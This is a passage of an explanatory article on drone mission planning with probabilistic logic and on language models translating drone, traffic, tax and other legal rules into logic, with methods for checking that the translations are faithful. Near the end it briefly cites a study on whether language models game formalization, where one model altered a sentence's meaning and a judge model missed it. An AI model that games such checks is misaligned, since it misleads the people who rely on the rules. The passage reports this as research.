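Here N is the number of points on the route (no longer the number of map copies), and P(τₙ) is the landscape's value at the nth point. The flight gets clearance if J is below a chosen threshold.

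An average can hide a bad stretch. If 99 of a route's 100 points each have a 0.999 probability of being lawful and the other has a probability of 0.05, J is only about 0.01. The route would pass a threshold of 0.05 even though it almost certainly breaks the rules at that one point. The paper recognises that long journeys can offset such stretches and suggests a second threshold to exclude them individually. Even with both thresholds, the system doesn't calculate the probability that the entire flight is lawful, which would require accounting for how one misplaced road affects many neighbouring points.

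If a route fails, the software can vary the mission's conditions to find out why. In the paper's example, it rejected a daytime flight under a "standard" licence. It then tried other combinations and found no valid route at night under the same licence, but the daytime flight was acceptable under a less restrictive "special" licence. One practical advantage of explicit rules is that the operator learns which condition to change.

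### How many positions are enough?

ProMis's running time grows in proportion to the number of positions, so doubling a grid's resolution in both directions makes the computation take about four times as long. Estimating the spatial relations and running the logical inference each take roughly half of the total time.

Since the program calculates every position separately, several processors can share the work without loss of accuracy. Kohaut and colleagues used the eight cores of an ordinary desktop processor. Dividing the area into smaller tiles sped up the calculation until managing the separate processes took more time than the division saved.

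The other option is to calculate fewer positions and fill in the gaps by interpolation. In the middle of a large park the values hardly change, so a few positions are enough, while the edge of a permitted zone needs many more. The 2025 paper started with a grid of 10 by 10 positions and compared three ways of adding to it:

- An even grid with steadily increasing resolution.
- Extra positions where the entropy of nearby values is high, which roughly means where they are most mixed.
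- Extra positions where a Gaussian process is least certain. This is a statistical model that estimates the values between known points and also how reliable each estimate is.

The researchers compared the results with a finer landscape of 200 by 200 positions. Choosing positions adaptively was more efficient than using an even grid. Flade and colleagues had found the same when using a Gaussian process to estimate distances to roads, but they warn that the method needs careful tuning.

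These comparisons use the average error over the whole landscape, which is not the most important measure for safety. A 10 by 10 starting grid over a square kilometre has positions roughly 100 metres apart. A forbidden strip 10 metres wide could run between them, and missing it would barely change the average. If all the values nearby are the same, nothing would direct an adaptive method to sample there either.

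### Recomputing only what has changed

The original method took about 42 seconds to calculate a landscape of 40,000 positions over New York, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time. Operators could use ProMis to check a flight in advance against fixed features such as parks and buildings, but not to keep track of other aircraft during the flight.

Most of that calculation is repetition. In the worked example, suppose that new values for `change(x0)` arrive constantly while the map stays the same. The sum of seven products takes 21 multiplications and 6 additions each time. But everything that doesn't involve `change(x0)` is constant, so the formula reduces to

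P = 0.7572 + 0.2043 × P(no change)

The program can store the two constants, so updating the answer for a new probability that nothing has changed takes one multiplication and one addition. The answers are the same as before, 0.931 for a probability of 0.85 and 0.859 for 0.5.

Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning*, automated this idea with what they call reactive circuits. A circuit is the formula drawn as a network, in which numbers enter at one end and pass through additions and multiplications to the result. A reactive circuit also stores intermediate results and works in four steps:

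1. It estimates how often each input changes.
2. It groups inputs that change at similar rates.
3. It rearranges the formula so that frequently changing inputs enter near the end of the calculation, and the results from stable inputs can stay in memory.
4. When a new value arrives, it recalculates only the stored results that depend on that value.

The rearrangement uses the rule ab + ac = a(b + c), so it doesn't change the answer. The circuit can repeat it during flight, for instance when two drones approach each other and the distance between them starts to change quickly. Storing more results makes updates faster but takes more memory.

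The answer is exact only if the circuit responds to every change. In practice, the user sets a minimum size of change, and the circuit doesn't respond to anything smaller. A higher minimum reduces computation but leaves the landscape slightly out of date.

Kohaut and colleagues also designed Resin, a programming language for these circuits in which programmers can name the data stream that updates each fact. ProMis now uses Resin for its rules, according to *Probabilistic Mission Design*, Honda Research Institute Europe's page for the software's current release, version 4.0.0. PyPI, which distributes the package, verified that release on 29 October 2026.

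The first test used seven simulated drones and one rule, that the situation is unsafe if any two of them are less than 25 metres apart. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so 2²¹ − 1 assignments, or about two million, make the situation unsafe. The reactive circuit was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that recalculated the full sum each time. However, a program could avoid that sum, as with the shortcut above, by multiplying the probabilities that each pair keeps its distance and subtracting the result from 1, which takes 21 operations. The paper states that it starts from the unsimplified formula, but this makes the speed-up look larger than it would against a program that avoided the full sum.

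### Ten updates a second over New York

In March 2026 the same group combined reactive circuits with ProMis in *Right in Time* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026). They calculated a landscape for about 64 square kilometres of New York City, including parts of the Hudson and East Rivers. The rules allowed flight over water, over parks and near main roads, as long as the drone stayed more than 200 metres from hospitals and more than 100 metres from ships and other drones.

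The simulated drones took off from three imaginary airports, flew to random destinations at a constant 100 km/h and reported their positions twice a second. For ship traffic, the researchers replayed recorded position reports from actual vessels at the original pace. The map came from OpenStreetMap and did not change during the test.

The system updated the whole landscape about ten times a second, roughly 400 times faster than the earlier version, which took 42 seconds per update. This was fast enough to include each drone's latest report. Updates took longer whenever new ship data arrived. Reactive circuits account for only part of the speedup, because the system also calculates all positions together instead of one by one.

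The trade-off was a coarse grid. With 200 by 200 positions over 64 square kilometres, neighbouring positions are about 40 metres apart, compared with one metre in the Darmstadt test. That spacing may be adequate for a rule about staying 200 metres away from a hospital, but it is too coarse for one about flying within 15 metres of a road, because the entire permitted strip can fit between two positions. The paper lists the fixed grid as a limitation, along with the time needed to prepare very large sets of rules and the risk of relying on OpenStreetMap where its coverage is poor.

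These updates are fast enough that a landscape could guide a drone in flight, and the group's Constitutional Controller uses landscapes to steer. However, the New York test did not involve any real drone flights.

### What does 0.931 mean?

The *ProMis* documentation calls its result a "weighted belief" about whether the encoded rules are satisfied. So 0.931 is how strongly the program's inputs support the conclusion that the rules hold at x0, if the rules and the error models are correct. It is not the probability that a court would find the flight lawful.

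A court, by contrast, would hear evidence about where the drone and the building actually were, and if the distance turned out to be 48 metres, a probability calculated beforehand would not change that. It would also apply all of the law, including rules that nobody had encoded. None of the printed ProMis programs contains the EU's 120-metre height limit, for example, so a drone could fly at 200 metres with a computed probability close to 1 throughout. The probability also doesn't reflect doubt about what a legal term means unless an engineer has added that doubt as a fact, like `broad_reading` in the loose-crowd example.

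The error models matter just as much. Doubling both standard deviations in the worked example lowers the probability at x0 from 0.931 to 0.844. That is reasonable, since a drone should be more cautious when its map is less accurate. But when a position probably breaks the rule, a less accurate map raises the computed probability that it is lawful. If the nearest building is probably 45 metres away and the rule requires more than 50, a standard deviation of 5 metres gives a probability of 0.159, and one of 10 metres gives 0.309. A strict threshold such as 0.95 still excludes this position, but a planner that only minimises the route's average cost might not.

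For the published landscapes, the researchers chose the error model themselves. They applied the same model to every feature on the map, which Flade and colleagues call "a stark simplification". Better estimates are possible. Some of the same researchers had already shown how a vehicle can estimate the map error for a stretch of road by comparing the map with its own measured position. Buildings and parks would need a similar method.

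A surveyor could test ProMis's probabilities directly by visiting several hundred positions to which it gives a probability of around 0.93 and checking whether the encoded rules hold at about 93% of them. The published accuracy tests compare coarse landscapes with finer ones from the same program, so they measure only the error from interpolation. Without such a survey, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.95 can't know how often the drone will be too close to a building.

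## Language models that translate rules into logic

ProMis calculates whether a position satisfies rules that someone must first write. Kohaut and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek write them for an operator. They gave it the hand-written program from their four test settings as an example, explained what the parts of a ProMis program do, and told it to define `landscape` and use the relations `distance`, `over` and `change`. The request was for a flight in New York's Central Park, and ProMis computed a landscape from DeepSeek's program.

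Kohaut and colleagues demonstrate this on a single request, showing its program and landscape, but do not measure how often DeepSeek gets such programs right. They suggest sending the solver's error messages back to the model so it can correct its code, and training a specialised model to reduce errors of meaning. The example program contains the mistaken rule that lets a battery gain charge in flight, and a model that imitates the program closely could copy the mistake into every new mission.

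An operator can at least look at the resulting map and notice that the lake is missing. Legal text is harder to translate because it is long and full of cross-references, and its authors are not available to explain what they meant.

### An overtaking ban in five steps

Applying a legal rule by computer takes five steps: finding the provisions that apply, fixing a vocabulary of predicates, extracting the rule's conditions and exceptions, writing the code, and encoding the facts of the case. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) works through a German traffic rule that forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane when they overtake on a road with a solid white line.

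A car stuck behind a tractor needs the provisions on overtaking and road markings, but not the ones on level crossings. Jian and colleagues select provisions by comparing tags. Each provision has a set of tags, K, that describes when it applies, and the current scene has its own set, Q. The provision applies if every tag in K is also in Q, which mathematicians write as K ⊆ Q. With invented tags, the overtaking rule might look like this:

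K = {two-way road, solid line, overtaking}

Q = {road, two-way road, solid line, overtaking, rain}

The rule applies here, but if snow hides the line from the camera, "solid line" is missing from Q, and the software drops the provision before logical reasoning begins.

Zin and colleagues gave their language model a vocabulary of 60 predicates, such as `driving_on` and `separated_by_line`, taken from existing hand-written translations of traffic rules. The model could add a new predicate if none of these fitted. Their method does not yet handle these additions, so a new predicate's name might not match the one that the car's sensors supply.

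The model then breaks the rule into parts:

- Agent: the driver
- Main action: overtaking
- Method: using the oncoming lane
- Condition: driving on a road with a solid white line
- Type of rule: prohibition
- Exceptions: none

It also writes down the rule's unstated assumptions, for example that the road has at least one lane in each direction and that the line runs between them. Then it describes the scene in a few sentences. These steps matter because the code has to refer to both lanes, and the rule mentions only one.

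Next comes the code. With the variable names shortened, it reads:

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
    driving_on(D, L1), driving_on(V, L1),
    adjacent(L1, L2), oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
    separated_by_line(L1, M, L2), solid_white(M),
    do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L2)).
```

D is the driver, V the vehicle ahead, L1 and L2 the two lanes and M the marking between them. The last condition limits the ban to overtaking in the oncoming lane. Without it, the program would also forbid a motorcyclist from passing a bicycle within the same lane.

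Finally, the program needs the facts of the case. For the car behind the tractor, they could be:

```
driving_on(car, lane1).
driving_on(tractor, lane1).
adjacent(lane1, lane2).
oncoming_lane(lane2, lane1).
separated_by_line(lane1, line1, lane2).
solid_white(line1).
do_by(overtake(car, tractor), use_lane(car, lane2)).
```

The first six come from sensors and a map, and the seventh from the car's own plan. Together they make the query `prohibited(overtake(car, tractor))` succeed.

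All seven are necessary. Unlike the park rule, this one is a prohibition, so any missing fact makes the program more lenient. For example, the map software might write `adjacent(lane2, lane1)` instead of `adjacent(lane1, lane2)`. A person would read these as equivalent, but Prolog treats them as different facts, so the prohibition no longer applies. The program also stops reporting a violation once the car has pulled out and committed it, because the car is no longer in `lane1`.

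### Fifteen rules out of twenty

In September 2026, Zin and colleagues tested this approach on 20 rules about the solid white line, which they had taken from German court decisions and translated into English. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a single prompt with four stages: extracting the parts of the rule, describing the scene, writing the logic and formatting the output. For comparison, they gave the same model 19 worked examples and asked it to write Prolog directly. They tested this second method on the rules in ordinary language and in a restricted form of English closer to logic.

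The researchers then judged each translation by hand, counting it as correct if the code ran and kept the rule's meaning. The four-stage prompt produced 15 correct translations out of 20 (75%), compared with 12 (60%) for ordinary language and 11 (55%) for restricted English.

With only 20 rules, the ranking of the prompts could easily be luck. The four-stage prompt and the ordinary-language prompt gave different results on only five rules, and the four-stage prompt was right on four of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. All 20 rules concern the same road marking. Each was a short, self-contained statement, so the test did not show whether the model could find the rule in a statute. The method needs no human help during translation, but people wrote the programs that supplied its list of predicates.

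With the ordinary-language prompt, the model described a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left as one for traffic doing both. All three methods failed on a rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They also failed on two rules that give drivers no instruction. Under one, crossing the line is not in itself a breach of the separate ban on overtaking. Under the other, a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. Such rules don't fit a format designed for a driver's obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

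The model also had trouble with vague terms and time. It translated a requirement to keep a safe distance into a predicate called `safe_distance` without specifying the distance. This is faithful to the text, but the program can't use it until someone supplies a number. The model tended to turn an instruction to stop until the light turns green into a fixed ban, because the Prolog vocabulary had no way to express "until". It often handled exceptions that begin with "unless", but it did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. A drone program would need such priorities to rank the law above an operator's order.

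### Tax, baggage, immigration and housing

Dou and colleagues tested translation on far more material. Their benchmark, DEONTICBENCH, contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task consists of the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question. A model can answer directly or write a Prolog program containing the rules and facts, which a Prolog system then runs. The main results are for small sets of especially hard tasks, including 35 tax calculations, so they don't show how well models do on ordinary cases.

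OpenAI's o3 got the best score on the hard tax calculations, 44.4%, by writing Prolog without any worked examples. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the best macro-F1 score, which gives both answers equal weight, was about 47 out of 100.

Adding worked examples to the prompt raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%, but lowered its score on tax calculations from 44.4% to 15.2%, below the 33.5% it got by answering directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the tax calculations without Prolog (41.2%) than with it (about 22%). The margins of error are around 15 percentage points, and newer models have overtaken all of these. Still, the results don't justify assuming that writing a program first makes a model's answer more accurate.

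Dou and colleagues also examined the tasks that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed at every attempt, and found that the cause depended on the subject. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 93% of these cases. In the tax calculations, the most common error was encoding the facts wrongly after finding the right rule, for instance by giving someone the wrong filing status. In the baggage fee tasks, most errors were in the arithmetic. Drone law probably resembles housing law, since its arithmetic is simple but an exception may be in a different article or even a different regulation.

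Prolog does have one practical advantage. Models that wrote programs more often produced no answer, usually because the code didn't run, while models that answered directly more often gave a wrong answer. For a drone, code that doesn't run is better than a wrong answer, because the operator finds out about the problem before take-off.

### Finding the right provisions

Models that often apply the wrong rule may do better if they can search the law instead of receiving all of it at once. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file and let the model search it with ordinary command-line tools and run Python for calculations. The model then answered the question directly instead of writing a logical program, so the experiment tests only how well models find and apply rules.

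On the 35 hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% with the better of two main search set-ups. Qwen3.5-35B, a small model with freely available weights, fell from 34% to 11%. Dou and colleagues conclude that searching helps the strongest models and harms weaker ones. But the largest Qwen3.5 model, also freely available, rose from 53% to 77%, the best result of any model on this task. It fell from 19% to zero on baggage fees.

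Part of the decline is due to a ten-minute limit on each attempt. With this set-up, the open models ran out of time in about a quarter of all attempts, and these were counted as wrong answers. An engineer who translates a regulation once, months before a flight, would have no reason to impose such a limit.

Jian and colleagues prepare the search in advance by having a language model decide which of 227 scenario tags belong to each provision of Chinese traffic law. Without special training, the model found nearly all the right tags, but about four in five of the tags it chose were wrong. It tended to link any provision that mentions traffic lights to intersections, presumably because the two often occur together. The researchers then trained a short numerical prompt for each tag without changing the model itself. With these prompts, the model still found about 95% of the right tags, and only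 about a quarter of its choices were wrong. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative.

Under the subset test, a wrong tag is worse than a missing one. If a ban on overtaking is wrongly tagged "intersection", the software will ignore it outside intersections. If the ban lacks a tag it should have, it will apply in too many places, which is inconvenient but usually safer.

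In the next stage, the system retrieves the provisions for a scene, and a language model restates them as things the vehicle must or must not do. Jian and colleagues tested this on 896 combinations of tags derived from 5,897 traffic scenarios. The system scored 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. The paper gives the improvements as 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled.

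These scores measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer, which is a weak test for legal text. "Overtaking a vehicle that is turning left" and "overtaking a vehicle that is turning right" share six of their seven words and would score 0.86. The output is also in ordinary language, so a logical reasoner couldn't use it without further translation. It has had a practical use, though. In a field test with 20 self-driving systems, an onboard monitor checked the vehicles against requirements from traffic law and found that 85% of them illegally crossed or straddled lane markings, and experts confirmed the results.

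### A tax form, cell by cell

Tax forms are easier to translate than statutes. The tax authority has already chosen the relevant provisions, put them in order and written an instruction for each box. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, used this structure to translate 26 US federal and state forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their method, published in October 2026, has four steps:

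1. Software extracts every box, or cell, from the form and creates an empty function for each one that needs a calculation.
2. A language model fills in the functions, following the official instructions.
3. The program runs on a few sample tax returns for which the correct value of every cell is known.
4. The model rewrites any function that gave a wrong value, and the program runs again, for up to 20 rounds.

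The sample returns came from OpenTaxSolver, which is free tax software. For the final test, the researchers froze the finished program and ran it on returns from TaxCalcBench, a separate collection written by accountants. The models had not seen these returns during translation or repair.

Han and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. In one-pass translation, the model writes the program once and nobody corrects it. In self-debugging, the model sees the results of running the program and revises it, but nothing directs it to particular cells. The table shows the percentage of test returns for tax year 2025 in which every cell was correct:

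| Model | One-pass translation | Self-debugging | Law and Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 got every return right with either repair method. When it filled in the returns directly, without writing a program, it got 38% right, or 66% with web search. The two sets of results may not cover exactly the same returns. The paper reports 51 test returns, but the percentages in the table fit 40 and those for direct answers fit 50. This mismatch is too small to explain the gap in accuracy.

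It is much less clear that Law and Order is better than ordinary self-debugging, which equalled or beat it on every model except GPT-5.5. The results for tax year 2024, which cover three of the models, are almost the reverse. Law and Order beat self-debugging with GPT-6 (100% against 86.3%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (92.2% against 76.5%), but only matched one-pass translation with both. With GPT-5.5, self-debugging scored 72.5% and Law and Order 35.3%, mainly because a single mistake in the line that calculates the refund gave the wrong result for every return with a refund. Strong models seem able to write very accurate programs for this kind of text, and running the program on known cases usually seems to help, however the model receives the results.

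A perfect score also leaves some of the program untested, because the test returns covered about 73% of its branches (the alternative paths a calculation can take). To look beyond the test cases, Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's translation and tried to prove that each always gives the same value as a reference version. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven contained errors by the model, and for the seventh, the reference was wrong.

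One of the errors was in a Virginia form that gives an exemption to people aged 65 or over. The model's function looked for an entry called `SpouseDOB`, but the label in the data was `SpouseDOB:`, with a colon. The function never found the spouse's date of birth, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or over. The program ran normally but gave the wrong answer, as with `pedestrian` and `person_below` in the park program.

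The tax method works because someone knows the correct value of every cell in a completed return and can see which function to rewrite. Drone law has no equivalent of such a return, and a flight rule usually gives only a final yes or no. Engineers could create an equivalent by describing a few hundred sample flights and having lawyers decide which predicates in the rules are true for each one. That would take a lot of work, but they could reuse the flights to test each new translation.

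### Drafting the rules before take-off

In *NeuroSymLand*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps drones choose a safe place to land. They used the language model o3 to draft its rules in advance, in the probabilistic logic language Scallop, and had experts review them. In flight, the drone runs a fixed set of approved rules without using a language model.

The drafts draw on a fixed vocabulary of 19 kinds of object, 7 attributes and 10 spatial relations, which the vision software also uses. In Prolog notation, two of the rules are:

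```
hazard(X) :- landable_area(X), water(Y), near_to(X, Y).
safe(X)   :- landable_area(X), \+ hazard(X).
```

An earlier paper, *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025), explains the review in more detail. The language model's prompt contains a description of a scene, the current rules, examples of good and bad rules, and constraints such as aviation safety guidelines. The draft rules then run on scenes that people have already checked, so any mistake is likely to be in the rules. An expert sees an image with the proposed landing areas and a short explanation of which rules had the most effect. If an area is too close to a small obstacle, the expert can say so in ordinary language. Software adds this comment to the prompt, the model drafts new rules, and the process repeats until the expert is satisfied.

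This lets people who can't program correct the rules, but they may overlook a rule that never takes effect. For example, one of the published rules makes it hazardous to land next to a `building`, but the vocabulary contains `roof`, `wall`, `window` and `door`, not `building`. The paper prints only a selection of the rules, so another one may well define the term. If none does, the program will never detect this hazard and will accept a landing spot beside a building unless another rule excludes it. The explanation lists only rules that took effect, so it wouldn't reveal the problem, but a simple automatic check that every predicate has a source would.

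In simulation, the system chose a safe spot in 61 of 72 scenes, compared with 58 for a version with hand-written rules. The hand-written rules also ignored probabilities, so it isn't possible to tell how much the language model's drafting contributed.

The same division of labour would suit legal rules. Laws change slowly enough that a lawyer and an engineer could check a language model's draft translation before any drone uses it. Operators' requests change more often, but many don't need new rules. Qian and colleagues let the operator switch between normal, emergency and rescue landings by changing how the system ranks the spots that have already passed the safety rules. A request that goes beyond such settings, like the one for Central Park, would still need a new program and someone to check it before the flight.

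## Checking that the translated rule means what the text says

A formalization is a translation of a rule into logic or code. It is syntactically valid if the compiler accepts it, and faithful if it means the same as an admissible reading of the source text. The compiler is not given the source text, so it can check only validity.

### One reversed inequality

The compiler therefore keeps syntax errors out of a ProMis mission landscape, but not errors of meaning. Suppose a law requires drones to stay more than 50 metres from buildings, and a language model writes the second of these lines instead of the first:

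```
may_fly(X) :- distance(X, building) > 50.
may_fly(X) :- distance(X, building) < 50.
```

Both lines compile. At a position about 30 metres from the nearest building, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the first line gives a probability close to 0 and the second a probability close to 1.

The operator would probably notice this mistake, because the landscape would show the gaps between houses as the best places to fly. Smaller mistakes are easier to miss. One branch of the ProMis example rule allows flight over a park within 15 metres of a main road. If that `<` becomes `>`, the landscape shows the middle of the park as open to flight instead of a strip along its edge, and this result looks quite natural.

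In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a translation compiles but doesn't mean what the original says. Their agent, based on GPT-5.2, translated 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of all 227 translations also passed when two language models graded their meaning. Human reviewers read the 67 translations that compiled but failed the grading, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

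The same experiments cast doubt on Kohaut and colleagues' suggestion of returning error messages to the model, which can change a rule's meaning to make it compile. Feedback from Lean produced most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the check on meaning.

Newer models make far fewer errors. When GPT-5.2 graded single-attempt translations, it accepted 21% of its own, but 83% of those by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations by the two newer models that compiled, and a closer review found real errors in only four, although Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers. When translators are this good, most of the translations a check rejects are correct, and somebody has to find the few real errors among them.

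### Trying the rule on known cases

The simplest check is to run a rule on situations where someone knows the right answer, as Han and colleagues did with tax returns. One imaginary flight 30 metres from a building exposes the reversed inequality. A thorough test also needs a flight at exactly 50 metres, because `> 50` and `>= 50` differ only at that distance.

Tests only catch errors in situations that someone thought to test. If an engineer forgets that drones need lights at night, all the test flights may take place by day, and nobody will notice that the model left that rule out of its translation.

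Amazon Web Services (AWS) generates some of the tests automatically in Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates company policies into logic and compares chatbots' answers with them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes the method. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together, searches the translated policy for varied situations. It returns each situation with the conclusion that follows from the rules, and a person only has to judge whether that conclusion matches the written policy. But if the translation has no predicate for lights, none of the situations will mention them.

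A solver can also find some faults without a set of known answers to compare against. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used a solver to check 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines. They checked whether all the requirements can hold together and, for each requirement, whether its condition can ever occur, whether anything could violate the requirement, and whether the others already imply it. They found two redundant requirements and no contradictions. The reversed inequality could pass all four checks, because none of them uses the source text.

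### Comparing several translations

Another check is to have one or more models translate the same text several times and see whether the results agree. For each pair of versions, the solver looks for a situation that one version allows and the other forbids. If there is none, the two are equivalent. Comparing the code word by word would not work, since two programs can look different and mean the same thing.

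Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times independently. One requirement in their explanation gives a temperature range of 33 to 40°C. Only some versions included the end points, and the solver returned exactly 33°C as a case where the versions differed. Of the 64 requirements, 12 produced conflicting versions. The model then reworded these 12 until all its translations agreed.

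Engineers can't reword a statute the way manufacturers can reword their own requirements. If the solver finds that two formal translations of a drone law give different results for a flight at exactly 120 metres, the question should go to a lawyer, and the model shouldn't be used to settle it by editing the text.

It is tempting to settle disagreements by majority vote. But if three of five translations of the park rule forget the people underneath, the majority is wrong in the dangerous direction. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, point out that a rule to be enforced doesn't have to be equivalent to its source. It only has to be sufficient, meaning that everything it allows is something the source allows. Their method has a solver arrange the candidates from strict to lenient. For the park, these might be:

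1. Never enter.
2. Enter if the whole park is empty.
3. Enter if nobody is below.
4. Always enter.

After confirming that the strictest candidate is sufficient, a language model judges each step to the next candidate by only the extra flights it would allow. Going from candidate 2 to candidate 3 adds flights over an empty part of an occupied park, which are lawful. Going from 3 to 4 adds flights over people, so the search stops at 3. The drone loses some lawful flights if the model wrongly refuses a step, but it can be allowed an unlawful flight only if the model wrongly accepts one.

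On 20 security rules from AWS, this method always chose a sufficient version, while majority voting chose an insufficient one for five of them. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it did no better than the vote and also rejected every candidate for another six rules. Twenty rules is a small sample, and among 152 further statements Acar and Goldweber found at least three where their method chose a version that was too lenient.

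Comparing translations can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose three models each mistranslate one rule in ten. If their errors are independent, all three get the same rule wrong only once in 1,000 rules. But if half of each model's errors come from phrases that mislead all three in the same way, they agree on a wrong translation for about 50 rules in 1,000. A shared vocabulary can also cause shared errors. If it has no predicate for crowd density, every model has to write the assembly rule without one. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares formulas from several models, found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalizing driving law.

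### From text to logic and back

In a round trip, a model translates the text into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. At each step, the model is given only the text or formula it has to translate. A solver then checks whether the two formalizations are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step has changed the meaning.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, which covers hunting and fishing. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, giving both a fixed vocabulary for each subject.

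When the two versions differed, a model diagnosed which step had first lost the meaning, and the software repaired that step and reran the later ones, up to three times. The researchers compared this with repairing a step chosen at random and with starting again from the original text. The table shows the percentage of rules for which the two versions were equivalent in the end:

| Rules | Translator | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
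|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed faults poorly. It placed the fault in the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, mostly because the prompt told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife. Repeated runs gave similar figures, except that the small advantage of using Claude's diagnoses over starting again disappeared for the wildlife rules.

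These percentages measure agreement, not correctness. A car or drone would use the first formalization. For traffic rules, Claude attributed only 25% of the faults to the first step, so about three-quarters of its repairs left that formalization unchanged and altered only the English description or the second formalization. Much of the improvement from 44.7% to 85.3% therefore probably came from removing false alarms rather than improving the rules.

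A small human review supports this. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing rules and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. If passing had nothing to do with faithfulness, a split at least this favourable to the check would occur about 21% of the time.

As a further check, a separate language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation. It flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning 1.45 to 2.52 times as often among failing rules as among passing ones. But it also flagged about 16% of the passing rules, and Amrollahi and colleagues warn that such models are unreliable on legal text.

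No kind of repair worked on 26 rules across the two subjects and two models. Some needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or limits that depended on another quantity. Exceptions were also difficult because the back-translation sometimes turned an exemption into a positive statement, and the last step then encoded the opposite of the original. The study treated each rule as self-contained, so it could not have caught a mistake like reading Article 6 of the EU drone regulation without the other regulation that qualifies it.

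### How a wrong rule survives the round trip

The last step of a round trip uses only a description of the first formalization, including any mistakes, and not the law itself. The reversed inequality becomes "a drone may fly if it is less than 50 metres from a building", which is translated back into `distance(X, building) < 50`, and the solver confirms that the two versions are equivalent. A condition omitted from the first formalization is also missing from the second, so the comparison doesn't reveal that error either.

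If the second and third steps were perfect, every formalization would pass, even a wrong one. The check can detect errors in the first step only because text that is hard to translate once tends to be hard to describe and translate again. As models improve, the check may therefore catch fewer of the remaining errors.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, provide evidence of this weakness. They took correct formulas, made one deliberate change to each, such as removing a negation, and translated the altered formulas into English and back. On two collections of simple sentences, the check rejected only 22.0% and 16.0% of the wrong formulas. On a third collection, with longer sentences, it rejected almost all formulas, right or wrong. The models were small, with around 7 billion parameters or fewer, but a better model would presumably reproduce a wrong formula even more reliably.

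The English description needs to be compared with the law, which a lawyer who can't read Prolog could do as long as the description is accurate. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* that language models explain formal access rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. When reviewers received summaries that software had checked against the formal rules, their accuracy on the hardest task rose from 39% to 93%. Amazon's service avoids the problem by producing its English descriptions from fixed "if … then …" templates.

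Leaving the comparison to another language model is riskier. In one case from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, by Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a predicate meaning that Max adores the design. A second model, acting as judge, missed the change.

### Readings from a grammar

FOL-Proof, which Clark and Katz presented in November 2026, doesn't use a language model to judge the translation. It analyses the original sentence with the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, and derives the readings that the grammar allows. Fixed rules convert these readings into logic, and a solver compares each with the language model's formula. There are four possible verdicts:

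- Certified: the formula is equivalent to at least one reading.
- Not derivable: the search was complete, and the formula matched none of the readings that the software can convert.
- Abstain: the search or the comparison was inconclusive.
- Invalid candidate: the formula is malformed.

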